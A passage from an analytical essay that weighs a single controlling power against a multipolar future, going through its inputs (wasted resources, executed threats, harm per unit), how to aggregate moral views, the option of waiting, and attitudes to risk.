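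MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this scale is arbitrary. Another method is to compare views in pairs, for example by assuming that the linear view and the view with no limit on bads agree about how bad a given amount of suffering is. The linear view then has the most at stake. They tried several methods on a choice between two options:

- The cautious option offered a 90 percent chance of a utopia confined to the solar system, with a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction.
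- The ambitious option offered a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia.

The scale that set extinction at 0 strongly favored the cautious option, and the pairwise method strongly favored the ambitious one. A statistical method that gives each view the same spread of values rated the two options nearly equal. The choice between one controller and many rulers would also depend on the method, because each method gives the most weight to different rows of the table.

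### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | What supports an estimate | Why the estimate is weak |
|---|---|---|
| w, waste | Military budgets, contest theory, arguments about defense in space | Rivals today aren't competing for everything |
| f, internal losses | Records of coups and successions | Obedient AI could remove most of the causes |
| c, disaster on the way | Past bids for dominance, surveys of AI researchers | Few cases, and the surveys ask about AI in general |
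| m and s, value without conflict | MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future achieves 5 to 10 percent | It is a personal judgment about all such futures together |
| t, executed threats | Extortion is fairly rare today | Laws and neighbors restrain today's extorters |
| k, harm per unit | Moral argument and MacAskill's weight of 4 to 10 | Nobody knows how cheaply advanced technology could produce extreme suffering |

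More data exist on w than on any other input, but w has much less influence than t and k. With m at 0.10 and S at 0.02, raising w from 0 to 50 percent lowers the break-even point for threats by a factor of less than three, while raising k from 1 to 100 lowers it by a factor of about 90. Better figures on arms spending would therefore do little to settle the argument, unless m and S are nearly equal.

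The inputs also aren't independent. A world whose members could reliably prevent executed threats would probably also waste less on weapons, and might trade more, which would raise m. Multiplying the inputs' separate averages can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose a multipolar future is equally likely to have m = 0.20 and w = 0, or m = 0 and w = 100 percent. The averages are 0.10 for m and 50 percent for w, which together give a value of 0.05, but the true average value is 0.10.

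### What the model leaves out

The comparison leaves out a third option, a federation that keeps the peace among many groups. It would be worth m, reduced by the share of resources it spent on enforcement. With m at 0.10, it could spend half of all resources on enforcement and still be worth 0.05, more than twice as much as a controller worth 0.02. This assumes that it kept threats from being carried out and that nobody took control of it.

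Neither formula includes rights or legitimacy. Someone may think nobody has the right to rule everyone without their consent, even if the result would be slightly better. MacAskill also sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just process. Forethought's essay on moral diversity leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the illegitimacy of coups, and predicts that including such considerations would favor sharing power more widely.

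The model also treats the choice as final, although people could learn more before making it. Suppose a multipolar future has an even chance of being worth −0.05, because executed threats turn out to be common, or 0.10, because they do not. Its average value is 0.025, slightly more than the 0.02 a controller would be worth. If people could wait to find out, and create the controller only if threats were common, the average would be 0.06. Waiting works only if little harm happens in the meantime and a controller can still be created afterward, which may not be possible once settlers hold distant galaxies that are easy to defend. Returning from an established controller to many powers would require the controller's consent or collapse. MacAskill's aim for the near future is "viatopia", a society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low and many possible futures are still open.

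Finally, the formulas ignore attitudes to risk. A controller worth 0.02 on average might offer a one-in-fifty chance of a perfect future and otherwise a future worth nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone can, without contradiction, rate such gambles highly and still think it wrong to take them. But the multipolar future may be a gamble too. If k is 100 and there is a 1 percent chance that executed threats use 8 percent of resources, the multipolar future would be worth 0.10 in 99 percent of cases and about −7.9 in the other 1 percent. Its average would also be 0.02, so a cautious person might prefer the controller.
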